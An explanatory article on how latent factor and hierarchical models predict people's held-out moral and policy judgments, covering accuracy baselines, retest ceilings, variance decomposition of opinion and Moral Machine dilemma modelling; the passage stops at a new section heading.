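# How well latent factor models predict individuals' held-out moral judgments

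## What is being predicted, and how success is measured

A latent factor model predicts a person's answer to one question from their answers to others. It assigns each person a few unobserved scores and each question a matching set of weights, called loadings. Fitting the model means finding the scores and loadings that together best reproduce the recorded answers. Psychologists developed models of this kind to score exams, political scientists use them to place voters and legislators on a left–right scale, and film sites use them to predict what a subscriber will like. Applied to moral and political questions, they can predict someone's view of assisted dying or the death penalty before anyone has asked. Researchers now also try to make these predictions with language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage.

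How good the guesses look depends heavily on which answers the researchers hid and how they kept score. The raw material is always a table with a row for each person and a column for each question, as in this invented one:

| | Should assisted dying be legal? | Should the state execute murderers? | Is eating meat wrong? | Must you keep a promise to a dead friend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | yes | ? |
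| Ben | no | yes | ? | ? |
| Chloe | yes | ? | yes | ? |
| Dev | no | yes | no | ? |
| Emil | yes | ? | ? | ? |

To test a model, researchers hide some of the answers they have collected, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden answers, which are called held-out judgments. They use answers they already have because nobody can check a prediction about a missing answer.

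Ben's view of eating meat is a missing cell. Missing cells are the easy case because the model has Ben's answers to other questions and other people's answers to this one. It can learn from those people which other views tend to go with a yes.

Emil is a new person with one known answer, a yes. The model can learn from everyone else how answers to different questions are related, but it has to estimate Emil's scores from that one answer. Bergner, Halpin and Vie (2023) describe two kinds of test in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering*. One hides cells at random across the table. The other sets whole rows aside, learns the questions' parameters from the remaining people, then estimates each new person's scores from some of their answers and checks the predictions on the rest.

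The promise question is an unasked question, meaning that the model has no answers to it from anyone. A plain factor model can't predict answers to such a question, because it estimates a question's loadings from people's answers. Prediction therefore requires other information, normally the question's wording. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) adds an intermediate case called retrodiction, in which the model predicts answers for a year when the survey didn't include the question, such as 2016 for a question asked in 2018. Their system did well on missing years but only modestly on unasked questions, so a good score on missing cells is poor evidence that a model can predict someone's answer to an unasked question.

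### The factor model, worked through

For a yes-or-no question the model is one line:

P(agree) = sigmoid(question intercept + person score · question loading)

The intercept reflects how readily people in general agree. The dot means that each of the person's scores is multiplied by the question's loading on the same factor, and the products are added up. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z into a probability between 0 and 1.

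Suppose the model has two factors, the assisted-dying question has intercept 0.2 and loadings (0.8, 0.4), and Ana has scores (1, −0.5). The total is 0.2 + (1 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that Ana will answer yes. Someone with both scores at zero would get sigmoid(0.2), or 0.55, and someone with Ana's scores but opposite signs would get 0.40. Even if every number here is exactly right, "yes" will be wrong for about three in ten people with Ana's scores.

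Fitting means finding the scores, loadings and intercepts that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Empty cells are left out of the calculation, so the method works even when many answers are missing. Scores and loadings are both unknown and multiply each other, which makes them hard to solve for together. A common solution, which Rafalab's *Latent Factor Models* describes for film ratings, is to hold one set fixed while solving for the other, then swap, and repeat. The factors capture the co-variation that remains after the averages are removed. In that chapter's data, after removing each viewer's general generosity and each film's general popularity, ratings of *The Godfather* still correlate 0.84 with ratings of its first sequel and −0.42 with ratings of *Sleepless in Seattle*.

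A factor's label, such as "social conservatism", is an interpretation that researchers add after fitting the model. The fit does not determine what a factor means, because researchers can rotate all the scores and counter-rotate all the loadings without changing any prediction.

Emil's single yes is most probable when Emil's scores are extreme, so a fit without regularization would give Emil extreme scores on the evidence of one answer. Regularization prevents this by penalizing large values. The fit maximizes the log-probability of the answers minus λ times the sum of the squared scores and loadings. A person with few answers then has scores near zero, close to the typical respondent's, and they move away from zero only as evidence builds up. Researchers choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out cells best.

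Researchers can also use held-out answers to choose the number of factors. Fit to answers the model has already seen can't guide this choice, because it always improves as factors are added. Bergner and colleagues simulated 1,000 people answering 60 questions from a known three-factor model. A one-factor fit predicted 71.8% of held-out answers, three factors 74.5%, and nine factors 74.2%. With a penalty in place, using too many factors reduced accuracy only slightly, and by less than using too few.

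Several fields use this model under different names. Item response theory, developed for scoring exams, starts with the Rasch model, which has one ability score per person, one difficulty per question and equal loadings. Letting the loadings differ and adding factors gives the formula above. Political scientists who use ideal-point models treat the score as a position on a political dimension, and often use a slightly different S-shaped curve. Researchers who build recommender systems call the model matrix factorization. They usually drop the sigmoid and predict the rating directly, as the sum of an overall average, a person effect, an item effect and the score-times-loading terms. The name refers to splitting one large table into two thin ones. Rafalab's toy example uses 252 numbers to represent 720 ratings of six films by 120 viewers.

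A language model can predict the same cell in two ways. In prompting, researchers give it a description of the person (demographics, earlier survey answers, or an interview transcript) and instruct it to answer as that person would. The result is a simulated respondent, often called a digital twin. In training, researchers adjust numbers inside or on top of the model until it reproduces recorded answers. Kim and Lee leave the language model unchanged, use it only to convert each question's wording into a list of 50 numbers, and learn a matching list for each respondent. The result is close to a factor model that also uses the questions' wording. A prompted model has normally had no access to anyone's answers to the target question from the survey at hand, while a factor model or a trained language model has had access to other people's answers, so a direct comparison is uneven unless researchers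 account for this difference.

### Keeping score

Accuracy is the share of held-out judgments that the model predicts exactly. For yes-or-no questions, a predicted probability of 0.5 or more usually counts as a yes. Accuracy therefore doesn't reflect the size of the probability, and a wrong prediction at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.95.

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. The most useful one here is the modal-answer baseline, which predicts the most common answer for everybody. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, computed it for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Random guessing got 35% right and the modal answer got 59.3%, so a method can reach 59.3% without distinguishing between individuals. Some researchers omit this baseline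 because it needs human answers to the question being tested. That objection is fair for questions nobody has been asked, but weaker for questions people have already answered, since the most common answer is known. Park and colleagues got 56.3% on a subset of 132 questions by using the most common answers from a public wave of the survey.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the predicted probabilities instead of the rounded predictions. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen held-out yes a higher probability of being a yes than a randomly chosen held-out no, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers pool all the questions, a model that predicts the same probability for every person on a given question can score above 0.5, because it correctly ranks a yes from a question nearly everybody agrees with above a no from one nearly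 everybody rejects. If they compute AUC separately for each question, that model scores 0.5.

For answers on a scale, a measure of accuracy should give near misses some credit. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) divide the mean error by the range of the scale and subtract the result from 1. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the prediction is 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Predictions that use no information about the person can also score high on this measure. Random answers scored 0.629 across the outcomes in their 19 studies, and always predicting the midpoint would score 0.75 if answers were spread evenly over the scale.

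Across-person correlation measures whether, on a single question, the people a model expects to answer higher actually do. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone gets no credit. But the measure ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Peng and colleagues imagine two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predictions based on demographics might be 3 and 3, each off by one point. A richer model might predict 3 and 5, which are also each off by one point but put the two people in the right order, so the correlation improves while the error stays the same. The right order is enough for a campaign deciding whom to call, but someone who wants to cast an absent person's vote needs the answer itself.

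Researchers can also compute a correlation across one person's questions, but readers can badly misinterpret it. Suppose people rate how wrong five acts are, from 1 to 7, and the model predicts each act's population average for everyone.

| Act | Population average | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing a pet | 6.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Keeping a lost wallet | 5.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Lying to an employer | 4.0 | 5 | 3 |
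| Swearing in public | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Eating meat | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

The averages correlate 0.95 with Ana's ratings and 0.92 with Ben's, even though the predictions use no information about either of them and the two depart from the average in opposite directions on every act. The correlations are high only because both agree that torture is worse than swearing. Real data show the same effect. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed the studies of Peng and colleagues and found that the average answer of all the other participants correlated 0.42 with a typical person's answers across questions, compared with 0.35 for the language model.

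Ahn and colleagues propose subtracting each question's human average from both the answers and the predictions, correlating what remains, and squaring the result. Their second check is to shuffle predictions among people. If the score does not drop when people are matched with someone else's predictions, it does not reflect anything specific to the individual.

### Dividing by people's own consistency

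People do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. The rate at which they do is called retest agreement, and Park and colleagues measured it at 79.5% after two weeks on their General Social Survey questions. It seems unfair to expect a model to match a person's answers more closely than that person does, so researchers often report normalized accuracy, which is accuracy divided by retest agreement. For example, a model with 70% accuracy has a normalized accuracy of 0.875 if retest agreement is 80%.

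Normalized accuracy gives a model full credit for the accuracy that the modal-answer baseline already achieves. On the numbers from Park and colleagues, predicting the most popular answer for everyone has a normalized accuracy of 59.3/79.5, or about 0.75, even though it uses no information about individuals. Describing this as "75% as accurate as the people themselves" would mislead readers. Progress can instead be measured from the baseline. If the baseline in the earlier example is 60%, the model's 70% covers half the distance from the baseline to the people's 80%, while its normalized accuracy is seven-eighths.

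Retest agreement is also not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. For example, Chloe might answer yes with probability 0.9, independently each time she is asked whether it is acceptable to lie to protect a friend. Two of her answers match when both are yes (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are no (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so she agrees with herself 82% of the time. But a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, which gives it a normalized accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82 = 1.10. The model does better because its prediction is constant, while both answers in a retest vary randomly. In general, if someone gives their favoured answer with probability p, always predicting that answer beats their self-agreement by (1 − p)(2p − 1). This difference is never negative when p is at least one half, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p is 0.75.

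On other measures, too, a predictor can do better than a person's own retest consistency. If a person's ratings scatter around a stable average with standard deviation s, two of their ratings differ by about 1.4s (root mean square), while a prediction of the average misses by only s. If the retest correlation is 0.64, a perfect predictor can reach a correlation of 0.80, the square root of 0.64. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, argued from simulations that agreement between the people who label data does not cap a machine's performance. Recommender researchers call the error that people's inconsistent re-ratings impose the "magic barrier". *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) treats further improvement as pointless once a system's error falls below this barrier.

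The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on the questions. Bergner and colleagues calculated this limit for the Rasch model, assuming every parameter is known exactly. It is 72.5% when abilities and difficulties follow the same standard normal distribution, and 98.3% when the questions are far too easy or far too hard for nearly everyone. A study can therefore report high accuracy even with a weak method if nearly everyone gives the same answer to most of its questions.

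Retest figures also depend on the time between the two surveys. Over a long gap, some people change their minds. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which uses panels with gaps of ten days and two years, treats human retest as a lower bound on reliability for that reason. Over a short gap, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would inflate the figure.

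### Where the differences between people come from

When a prediction about Ben fails, it matters a good deal whether Ben holds an unusual view or merely answered carelessly that day. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, built a model that keeps these apart. Behind each answer it puts a continuous leaning, which the answer options cut into slices:

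leaning = (question loading × person score) + the person's stable departure on this question + a disturbance on this occasion

The variance of the first term across people is the shared-factor variance, the part of their differences that their other answers can predict through factors common to the population. The variance of the second is the idiosyncratic variance, which reflects stable views that those factors don't predict. For example, Ben may hold conservative views on everything except cannabis and answer the same way every time. The variance of the third is instability, which covers slips, wavering and anything else that makes the same person answer the same question differently. The model assumes the terms are independent, so the three variances add up to the total.

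A single survey cannot separate all three parts of the variance. It shows how answers to different questions go together, which is enough to estimate the shared-factor part, b². But each answer still mixes a person's stable departure on that question, with variance w², and the disturbance of the day, with variance s². Asking the question again separates them, because the stable departure recurs and the disturbance does not. The variance of the leaning on one occasion is b² + w² + s², and its covariance between two occasions is b² + w². Subtracting the covariance from the variance gives s², and subtracting b² from the covariance gives w². When Lauderdale and colleagues dropped their second wave, their estimate of the shared-factor part barely changed, but they could no longer separate the other two.

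The parts differ greatly in how well they can be predicted. No method can predict a disturbance that is unrelated to all the data it is given. The factor model in question can't predict idiosyncratic variance either, but someone who has read an interview in which Ben talks about cannabis could predict his judgment on that issue. Which variance counts as idiosyncratic always depends on the factors in the model. In the data of Lauderdale and colleagues, adding a second factor moved variance from the idiosyncratic part to the shared part and left instability unchanged. Idiosyncratic opinions can still be important. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a book on British panel data, argues that they are widespread and significantly shape political choices.

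Variance component analysis is a more general tool for the same job and needs no factors. Several people judge several things, each more than once, and a regression with random effects divides the variance among people, things, person-by-thing combinations and a residual that does not repeat. In this method, "shared" usually refers to the variance between things, such as everybody finding torture worse than swearing. A modal-answer baseline relies on this consensus, which has nothing to do with shared factors. The person-by-thing component holds what is stable and particular about Ben's view of cannabis, including whatever a factor model could have predicted from his other views. Ahn and colleagues use this method to split the stable part of people's departures from each question's average into a person signal, which is a tendency to answer higher or lower than others on everything, and a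 person-by-item signal for the rest. The analysis shows how much stable variation there is to predict, but it takes a factor model or some other predictor to find out how much of it can be predicted.

Asking a question twice still cannot distinguish wavering from a real change of mind. If Dev opposed the death penalty in January and supports it in February, the disturbance term absorbs the change whether Dev was wavering or had been persuaded. Asking a third time helps. A real change of mind should last, making the second and third answers more alike than the first and third, while wavering alone leaves every pair of answers equally alike.

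## Americans' policy opinions: how much shared factors explain

A plain factor model can predict only the differences between people that shared factors capture. Lauderdale and colleagues estimate that a single factor captures about one-seventh of the variation in Americans' policy opinions. Stable views particular to one person and one issue make up about three-sevenths, and instability makes up the other three-sevenths.

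The answers come from a survey of 1,137 Americans that the political scientist David Broockman ran in early January 2014. In late February, 513 of them took part again. Thirteen questions were about particular policies, including taxes, gun control, immigration, abortion and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Each answer option described a specific policy. The middle option was the status quo, the options on either side matched the median positions of the Democratic and Republican parties, and the outer options were more extreme. Two people who want the same policy should therefore choose the same option, whereas on a scale from "disagree" to "agree" they might choose different points.

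### The model and the split

In the model of Lauderdale and colleagues, a person's leaning on a question is the sum of a shared-factor term, a stable departure from it, and a disturbance on the day they answer. The main version has a single political dimension, on which scores are normally distributed with variance 1, so the shared-factor term has variance b², where b is the question's loading. The model is an ordinal probit because the disturbances are also normal and the answer options are ordered. The cutpoints between the options account for each option's overall popularity, so agreement across the population adds nothing to the three variances.

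Averaged over the thirteen issues, the shared factor, ideology, accounts for 14% of the variance (95% interval 11% to 17%). Idiosyncrasy accounts for 42% (38% to 45%) and instability for 45% (41% to 48%); the total exceeds 100% because of rounding. Lauderdale and colleagues also simulated data from the fitted model, refitted the model to those data, and recovered the split almost exactly. This rules out a serious bias in the estimation, but the model itself could still be wrong.

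With a 14% share, a person's leaning on an issue can easily differ from what their score predicts. Take an issue with exactly the average split and a total variance of 1, so that the loading is 0.37, the square root of 0.14. If Ben's score is 2, Ben is more conservative than about 98% of people, and the expected leaning moves 0.75 to the right. A typical departure is 0.65 in either direction, and a typical disturbance is 0.67. Together, these would put someone as conservative as Ben to the left of the average person on this issue about one time in five.

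Issues differ widely, and few of the most ideological ones are also among those with the most stable answers. Medicare is the most ideological issue, followed by taxes, social security and health care, which also concern the size of government. The issues with the most stable answers are immigration, marijuana, gay rights and health care. People have fairly settled views on immigration and marijuana, but a single score based on their other opinions barely helps predict them. Answers to questions about unions have little ideological structure and are very unstable.

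The number of answer options also matters. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged all the options on each side of the status quo, leaving three-point scales, the ideology share rose from 14% to 20%, entirely because the instability share fell. People are more consistent about which direction they want policy to move than about how far it should go, so their answers are easier to predict when a study asks only for the direction.

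### From shares of variance to limits on prediction

These shares put a limit on the across-person correlation that any predictor can reach. Suppose a predictor knows the shared factor perfectly and nothing else. The leaning is the predicted part plus a remainder that is unrelated to it, so the covariance between prediction and leaning is just the variance of the predicted part. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

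correlation = b² / (b × total standard deviation) = b / total standard deviation

which is the square root of the factor's share of the variance. A share of 14% therefore allows a correlation of 0.37. The same formula gives the other limits in the table. Its last column converts each correlation into accuracy on a yes-or-no question that divides the population evenly, where guessing gets 50%.

| What the predictor knows perfectly | Share of variance | Highest correlation with one answer | Accuracy on an evenly split question |
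|---|---|---|---|
| One shared factor | 14% | 0.37 | 62% |
| Two shared factors | 24% | 0.49 | 66% |
| Everything stable about the person's view | 55% | 0.74 | 77% |

All of these limits apply to correlations with the leaning behind a person's answer. Correlations with the recorded answers would usually be a little lower, because the answer options are coarse.

On the same assumptions, one person's two answers to the same question correlate at 0.55, and they match 69% of the time if the question is evenly split. A predictor based on everything stable about the person would therefore be more accurate than the person's own earlier answer, for the same reason that a constant guess matched Chloe's answers more often than they matched each other. The 0.74 is a useful benchmark for the across-person correlations that researchers report for simulated respondents, though higher correlations are possible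 on questions that people answer more consistently.

In practice, a person's factor score has to be estimated from their other leanings. If the factor explained the average share of variance, 14%, on every issue, a prediction from someone's leanings on twelve issues would correlate about 0.30 with their leaning on a thirteenth. With a hundred issues, the correlation would be about 0.36. More questions of the same kind make the estimate more accurate, but they can't raise a one-factor model's correlation above 0.37.

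### Who is easier to predict

The averages hide large differences between people with more and less political knowledge. Broockman's survey included eight factual questions about politics, and Lauderdale and colleagues split the respondents at the median score. Ideology explained 23% of the variance and instability 38% in the more knowledgeable half, compared with 12% and 51% in the less knowledgeable half. The two groups also organized their opinions differently, which a model with one set of loadings for everybody will miss. Views on guns and unions were the best guide to other opinions in the low-knowledge group and among the worst in the high-knowledge group.

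Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether people's answers to policy questions change because the questions are vague or because the opinions themselves waver. Better questions would reveal settled views in the first case, but in the second there is no settled view for a model to find. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tested this with American and British panels. In a 1972–76 American panel, they averaged four economic questions into one scale, which should cancel much of the error in any single question. They then grouped people by the number of those issues on which they correctly placed the presidential candidates relative to each other. Scale scores correlated 0.88 over the four years for people who did so on all four issues, and 0.36 for people who did so on none.

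Bad questions can't easily explain that gap, because both groups answered the same ones. Careful respondents may do better at both tasks, but general political knowledge made much less difference in that panel, with correlations rising only from 0.57 in the bottom fifth to 0.67 in the top fifth. Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They found that knowing the parties' positions was associated with stable opinions mainly among people who agreed with their own party. They leave open whether people learn those positions because they care about an issue or adopt them because their party holds them.

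The shares also change over time. Hare (2021, *Constrained Citizens?*) fitted a factor model with changing loadings to American election surveys from 1980 to 2016. Social and cultural opinions became more closely tied to the left–right dimension, which already included economic opinions. People with little political sophistication were also catching up with the most sophisticated. The 14% therefore describes one set of issues in early 2014, and the same questions might well have given a lower figure in 1980.

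### Citizens and legislators

Broockman also asked state legislators some of the same questions, in a single survey wave. Using a one-wave version of the model, Lauderdale and colleagues estimate that ideology explains 55% of the variance among legislators and 15% among citizens on the issues both groups answered. By the square-root rule, predictions from ideology alone, if it were known perfectly, could reach a correlation of 0.74 with legislators' answers. Predicting citizens' answers as well would require knowing everything stable about each person's view.

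These shares of variance describe how well a model fits the answers it was fitted to, not how well it predicts answers left out of the fitting. Marble and Tyler (2021) tested prediction in *The Structure of Political Choices*. They reduced every question to two options, hid a random tenth of the answers, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this until every answer had been hidden once. Their baseline model has only an intercept for each question, which amounts to the modal-answer baseline.

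| Who answered what | Accuracy with one factor | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| US senators, 645 recorded votes, 2005–07 | nearly 90% | about 20 points |
| State legislators, Broockman's survey | about 83% | over 20 points |
| Political candidates, public questionnaire | about 75% | under 10 points |
| American public, 28 questions, 2012 | about 69% | 7 points |
| American public, 10 bills before Congress, 2012 | about 71% | 8 points |

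A one-factor model corrects about two-thirds of the baseline's errors for senators and state legislators, and about a fifth for the public. Marble and Tyler suspect that the model did worse on the candidates' questionnaire because the wording varied between states and years and 79% of the answers were missing.

Senators vote in public under pressure from their parties, and on different matters from those in most surveys, so the comparison could be unfair. Marble and Tyler checked for both problems. On bills that senators and survey respondents had both considered, one factor raised accuracy from under 60% to nearly 90% for senators and from 63% to 71% for the public. Broockman's legislators answered anonymously and were still far more predictable than citizens who took a parallel survey. Demographics explained part of the gap, since accuracy reached 79% among respondents who resembled senators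 in background. The rest seems to come from being a politician, which is a reason not to expect a method that works on legislatures to work as well on voters.

Roll-call scaling, the practice of placing legislators on a line or in a plane according to their recorded votes, is probably the main source of factor models' reputation in politics. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known version for the US Congress. It classifies a high share of votes correctly, but that share overstates the model's success for two reasons. First, many votes are lopsided, so a rule that assigns every legislator to the majority side already does well; it gets about 70% right in the Senate data above. Second, accuracy is usually measured on the same votes that produced the legislators' scores, not on held-out votes. This second problem is small for the Senate, where one factor still predicts nearly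 90% of hidden votes. It is larger for the public, where Marble and Tyler found that models with more than one factor were significantly more accurate on the fitted answers than on hidden ones.

### How much idiosyncratic opinion could a better model predict?

The 42% is the stable variation that this model, with one factor and thirteen questions, does not explain. Some of it might be predictable in other ways.

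The most obvious way to explain more of people's opinions is to add factors. In Lauderdale and colleagues' analysis, a second factor raised the share of variance explained by ideology from 14% to 24%. Marble and Tyler dispute that a second factor is worth adding, because more factors did not improve held-out accuracy in either of their two surveys of the public and reduced it in the one about bills. Both results can be correct. The share of variance is what the factors would explain if everyone's scores were known exactly, while held-out accuracy is also lowered by errors in estimating a second score from a couple of dozen answers.

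Weak regularization may cause part of the damage. Marble and Tyler's model allows much larger loadings than Lauderdale and colleagues' model does, and Bergner and colleagues found in their simulation that surplus factors do little harm under a penalty. But Marble and Tyler's procedure found the correct number of factors in simulated data of about the same size. They also note that similar models of film ratings can use 30 or more factors before overfitting hurts them. The limit of 0.49 for two factors looks optimistic for someone predicting opinions from a short political questionnaire.

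More questions could help in a different way if a survey asked several about each topic. If the only drug question is about marijuana, a factor model has to count nearly everything specific to drugs as idiosyncratic. With ten questions about drugs, a general attitude to drug policy could show up as a factor, and the answers to nine of them would help predict the tenth. Richer data about each person, such as an interview, could improve predictions further.

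Some of the 42% may not be opinion, because a respondent also looks stable if they misread an option the same way in January and February, or remember their first answer and repeat it. Marble and Tyler write that idiosyncratic preferences dominate voters' attitudes, but each of their surveys has only one answer per question, so the part they call idiosyncratic includes instability. By Lauderdale and colleagues' figures, about half of that part would change if the same people answered again.

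*Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* offers evidence that the stable part is real. In it, Vivyan and Lauderdale, two of the three researchers behind the American decomposition, used a British panel survey to compare three accounts of voters. In the first, voters have ideologically organized opinions and choose the party nearest to them. In the second, most people lack meaningful opinions on most issues, and any order in their answers comes from copying their party. In the third, people form real opinions on different sets of issues and combine them in ways that ideology doesn't predict. They found some truth in all three. Idiosyncratic opinions shaped political choices in the British data, which would be unlikely if they were only quirks in how people read the questions. A campaign or pollster that relies on left–right scores alone will therefore miss some of the opinions that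 affect votes.

### A moral counterpart

The American figures may not carry over to moral judgments, because parties bundle policy questions together and moral judgments often aren't bundled in this way. In *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, Jaeger and Wilks (2023) ran two studies of how far people think that other humans, animals and other entities deserve moral consideration, with 836 participants from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They split the variance in these judgments of moral concern into differences between the entities, differences between the people judging, and the interaction of the two. All three were substantial, and the interaction explained as much variance as either the entities or the judges did separately.

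The interaction covers cases such as Dev, who cares a lot about dogs and hardly at all about pigs. A factor model might predict some of that, for example if people who eat meat tend to make the same exception for farm animals. The rest is either idiosyncratic or unstable. People do waver on moral questions, such as when they give different answers to the same kidney transplant dilemma.

The split between entities, judges and interaction therefore doesn't match the one for policy opinions. Lauderdale and colleagues first removed differences between questions, and their shared factor could include both a general tendency to be generous and part of the interaction. Jaeger and Wilks show that knowing the entity and the judge's general generosity still leaves out a component as large as either. Nationality seems unlikely to explain this component, since an earlier version of the study, *A variance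 component analysis of the moral circle*, found few differences between the four countries.

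## The Moral Machine: predicting five dilemmas from eight

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when someone will die either way. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. A session has 13 dilemmas. In each, the visitor chooses whether the car stays on course or swerves, which decides who survives. The groups at risk are drawn from twenty characters, such as a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing on a green light or a red one.

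The Moral Machine data set is large but contains little about any one person. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million people, or about 14 per person, which is roughly one session. Answers per dilemma can also be scarce, because there are millions of different dilemmas. A plain factor model would often have no answers from other people to learn a dilemma's loadings from.

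### Weights on features, and a group to borrow from

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, avoid this problem by describing every dilemma with the same 18 features. They use a table of zeros and ones to convert characters and circumstances into features such as male, old, pregnant, doctor, human and crossing illegally. An old man, for example, counts once each as male, old and human. Every person has a weight for each feature. The value of an outcome to that person is the sum of its feature counts times their weights, and

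P(choose A) = sigmoid(value of A − value of B)

This model resembles the factor model, with the person's weights as scores and the dilemma's features as loadings. But here the loadings are known from the dilemma's description, so this model can predict choices in dilemmas that nobody in the data has faced.

Suppose option A saves three elderly adults and option B saves one child. Ana values each life at 1, plus 0.5 if the person is young, and cares about nothing else. A is worth 3 to her and B 1.5, so she chooses A with probability sigmoid(1.5), or 0.82. Ben differs only in adding 3 for youth. B is worth 4 to him, so he chooses A with probability sigmoid(−1), or 0.27. A single choice is weak evidence of whether Ana or Ben made it, since Ben still saves the three adults more than a quarter of the time.

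Eight such choices can't determine 18 weights, and some features may not appear in a person's eight dilemmas at all. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the weights of people in a group follow a multivariate normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for each feature and a covariance for each pair of features. They estimate this distribution and everyone's personal weights together, which makes the model hierarchical. Each person's estimated weights are a compromise between what fits their own choices and what is common in the group. If Emil's dilemmas provide no information about how Emil weighs doctors, Emil gets roughly the group's average weight for doctors. Regularization similarly pulls scores towards zero, but this model pulls weights towards the group's mean, and it pulls less on features whose weights vary more within the group.

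The covariances let the model use an answer about one feature to estimate the weight on another. Kim and colleagues give the example of infancy and pregnancy, since people who value one highly probably value the other highly too. Suppose both weights average 1 in the group, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If Chloe's weight on infancy is 2, the best estimate of her weight on pregnancy is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8, even if she has never seen a dilemma with a pregnant woman in it. In practice, eight choices leave the infancy weight uncertain, so the pregnancy estimate would move less than this.

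### The test

Kim and colleagues picked 10,000 respondents at random from those who had finished a session and kept each one's first 13 choices. From these they drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, treating each sample as one group. The model learned from the first eight choices of everyone in the sample and predicted the remaining five. They compared it with three simpler models:

| Simpler model | What it leaves out | What the full model's lead over it would show |
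|---|---|---|
| One set of weights on the characters, shared by everybody | Abstract features, personal weights and the group distribution | The combined value of all three |
| One set of weights on the 18 features, shared by everybody | Personal weights and the group distribution | The value of modelling individuals |
| Separate weights on the features for each person | The group distribution | The value of learning from other people |

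The difference between the two models with shared weights shows what the abstract features add on their own.

Accuracy rose with sample size for the full model and for both models with shared weights. It stayed flat for the model with separate weights, which estimates each person's weights without using other people's judgments. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies without reporting the numbers, but they describe the full model as improving on the simpler ones.

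The comparison with the model that uses shared feature weights matters most for predicting individuals. That model makes the same prediction for everyone who faces a given dilemma, so it serves as a modal-answer baseline where few people have seen the same dilemma. A lead over it would have to be fairly large to be convincing from one sample. With 128 people, there are only 640 held-out judgments, and at about 75% accuracy the margin of error would be more than three percentage points either way.

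Nobody in the test saw the same dilemma twice, so there is no measure of retest agreement to use as a ceiling when judging the model's accuracy. The model's probabilities can't replace that measure, because the sigmoid combines people's inconsistency with the effects of anything the features miss. A probability of 0.82 would mean that Ana gives the same answer on two occasions 70% of the time only if it reflected her inconsistency alone. If Dev always spares cyclists and the features don't include cycling, the model will treat Dev's consistent choices as random, and only a retest could show that they aren't.

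In data from 1,727 American respondents, Kim and colleagues found that people took longer on average to judge dilemmas where the model's probability was close to one half. This suggests that the model's predictions are less certain for dilemmas people find harder, but it doesn't show how often people would answer differently the next day.

### How much the group helps

In a later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate model to each of 200 Moral Machine users, with about 69 choices per person and weights on the characters alone. The models correctly predicted 60.1% of held-out choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their average log loss, a score that penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.69 from giving every choice even odds. A pooled model that also used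 only the characters, but shared one set of weights among millions of people, correctly predicted 71.9% of choices in dilemmas about pedestrians. The people and dilemmas differ, so the gap of nearly 12 points is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a person's own answers are a poor substitute for other people's, even when the person has given several times more than eight.

*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) rebuilt the hierarchical model for a German experiment in which 201 people drove a virtual car through 24 test dilemmas. The model predicted 82% of choices out of sample, more than a model that used the same weights for everyone. These dilemmas were simpler than the Moral Machine's, with six features instead of 18, so the 82% can't be used as the missing Moral Machine figure. Accuracy rose to 85.5% when the model also used people's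 ratings of general statements, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others, but this result varied a lot with how the data were split.

The normal distribution is the assumption most open to doubt. Sivill got better predictions by letting people's weights differ more from the group's. In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) tested the model on simulated respondents whose true weights they knew. Using information about the group beat fitting each person separately in every case, even when the weights were far from normal. But when the weights were skewed, a neural network, which can learn complicated patterns from examples, did better still without any information about the individual. Adding eight of the person's own answers made no significant difference to its predictions. These simulations don't establish how skewed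 real people's weights are, but they show that modeling the population accurately can improve predictions more than knowing a little about one person.

### What adding up features misses

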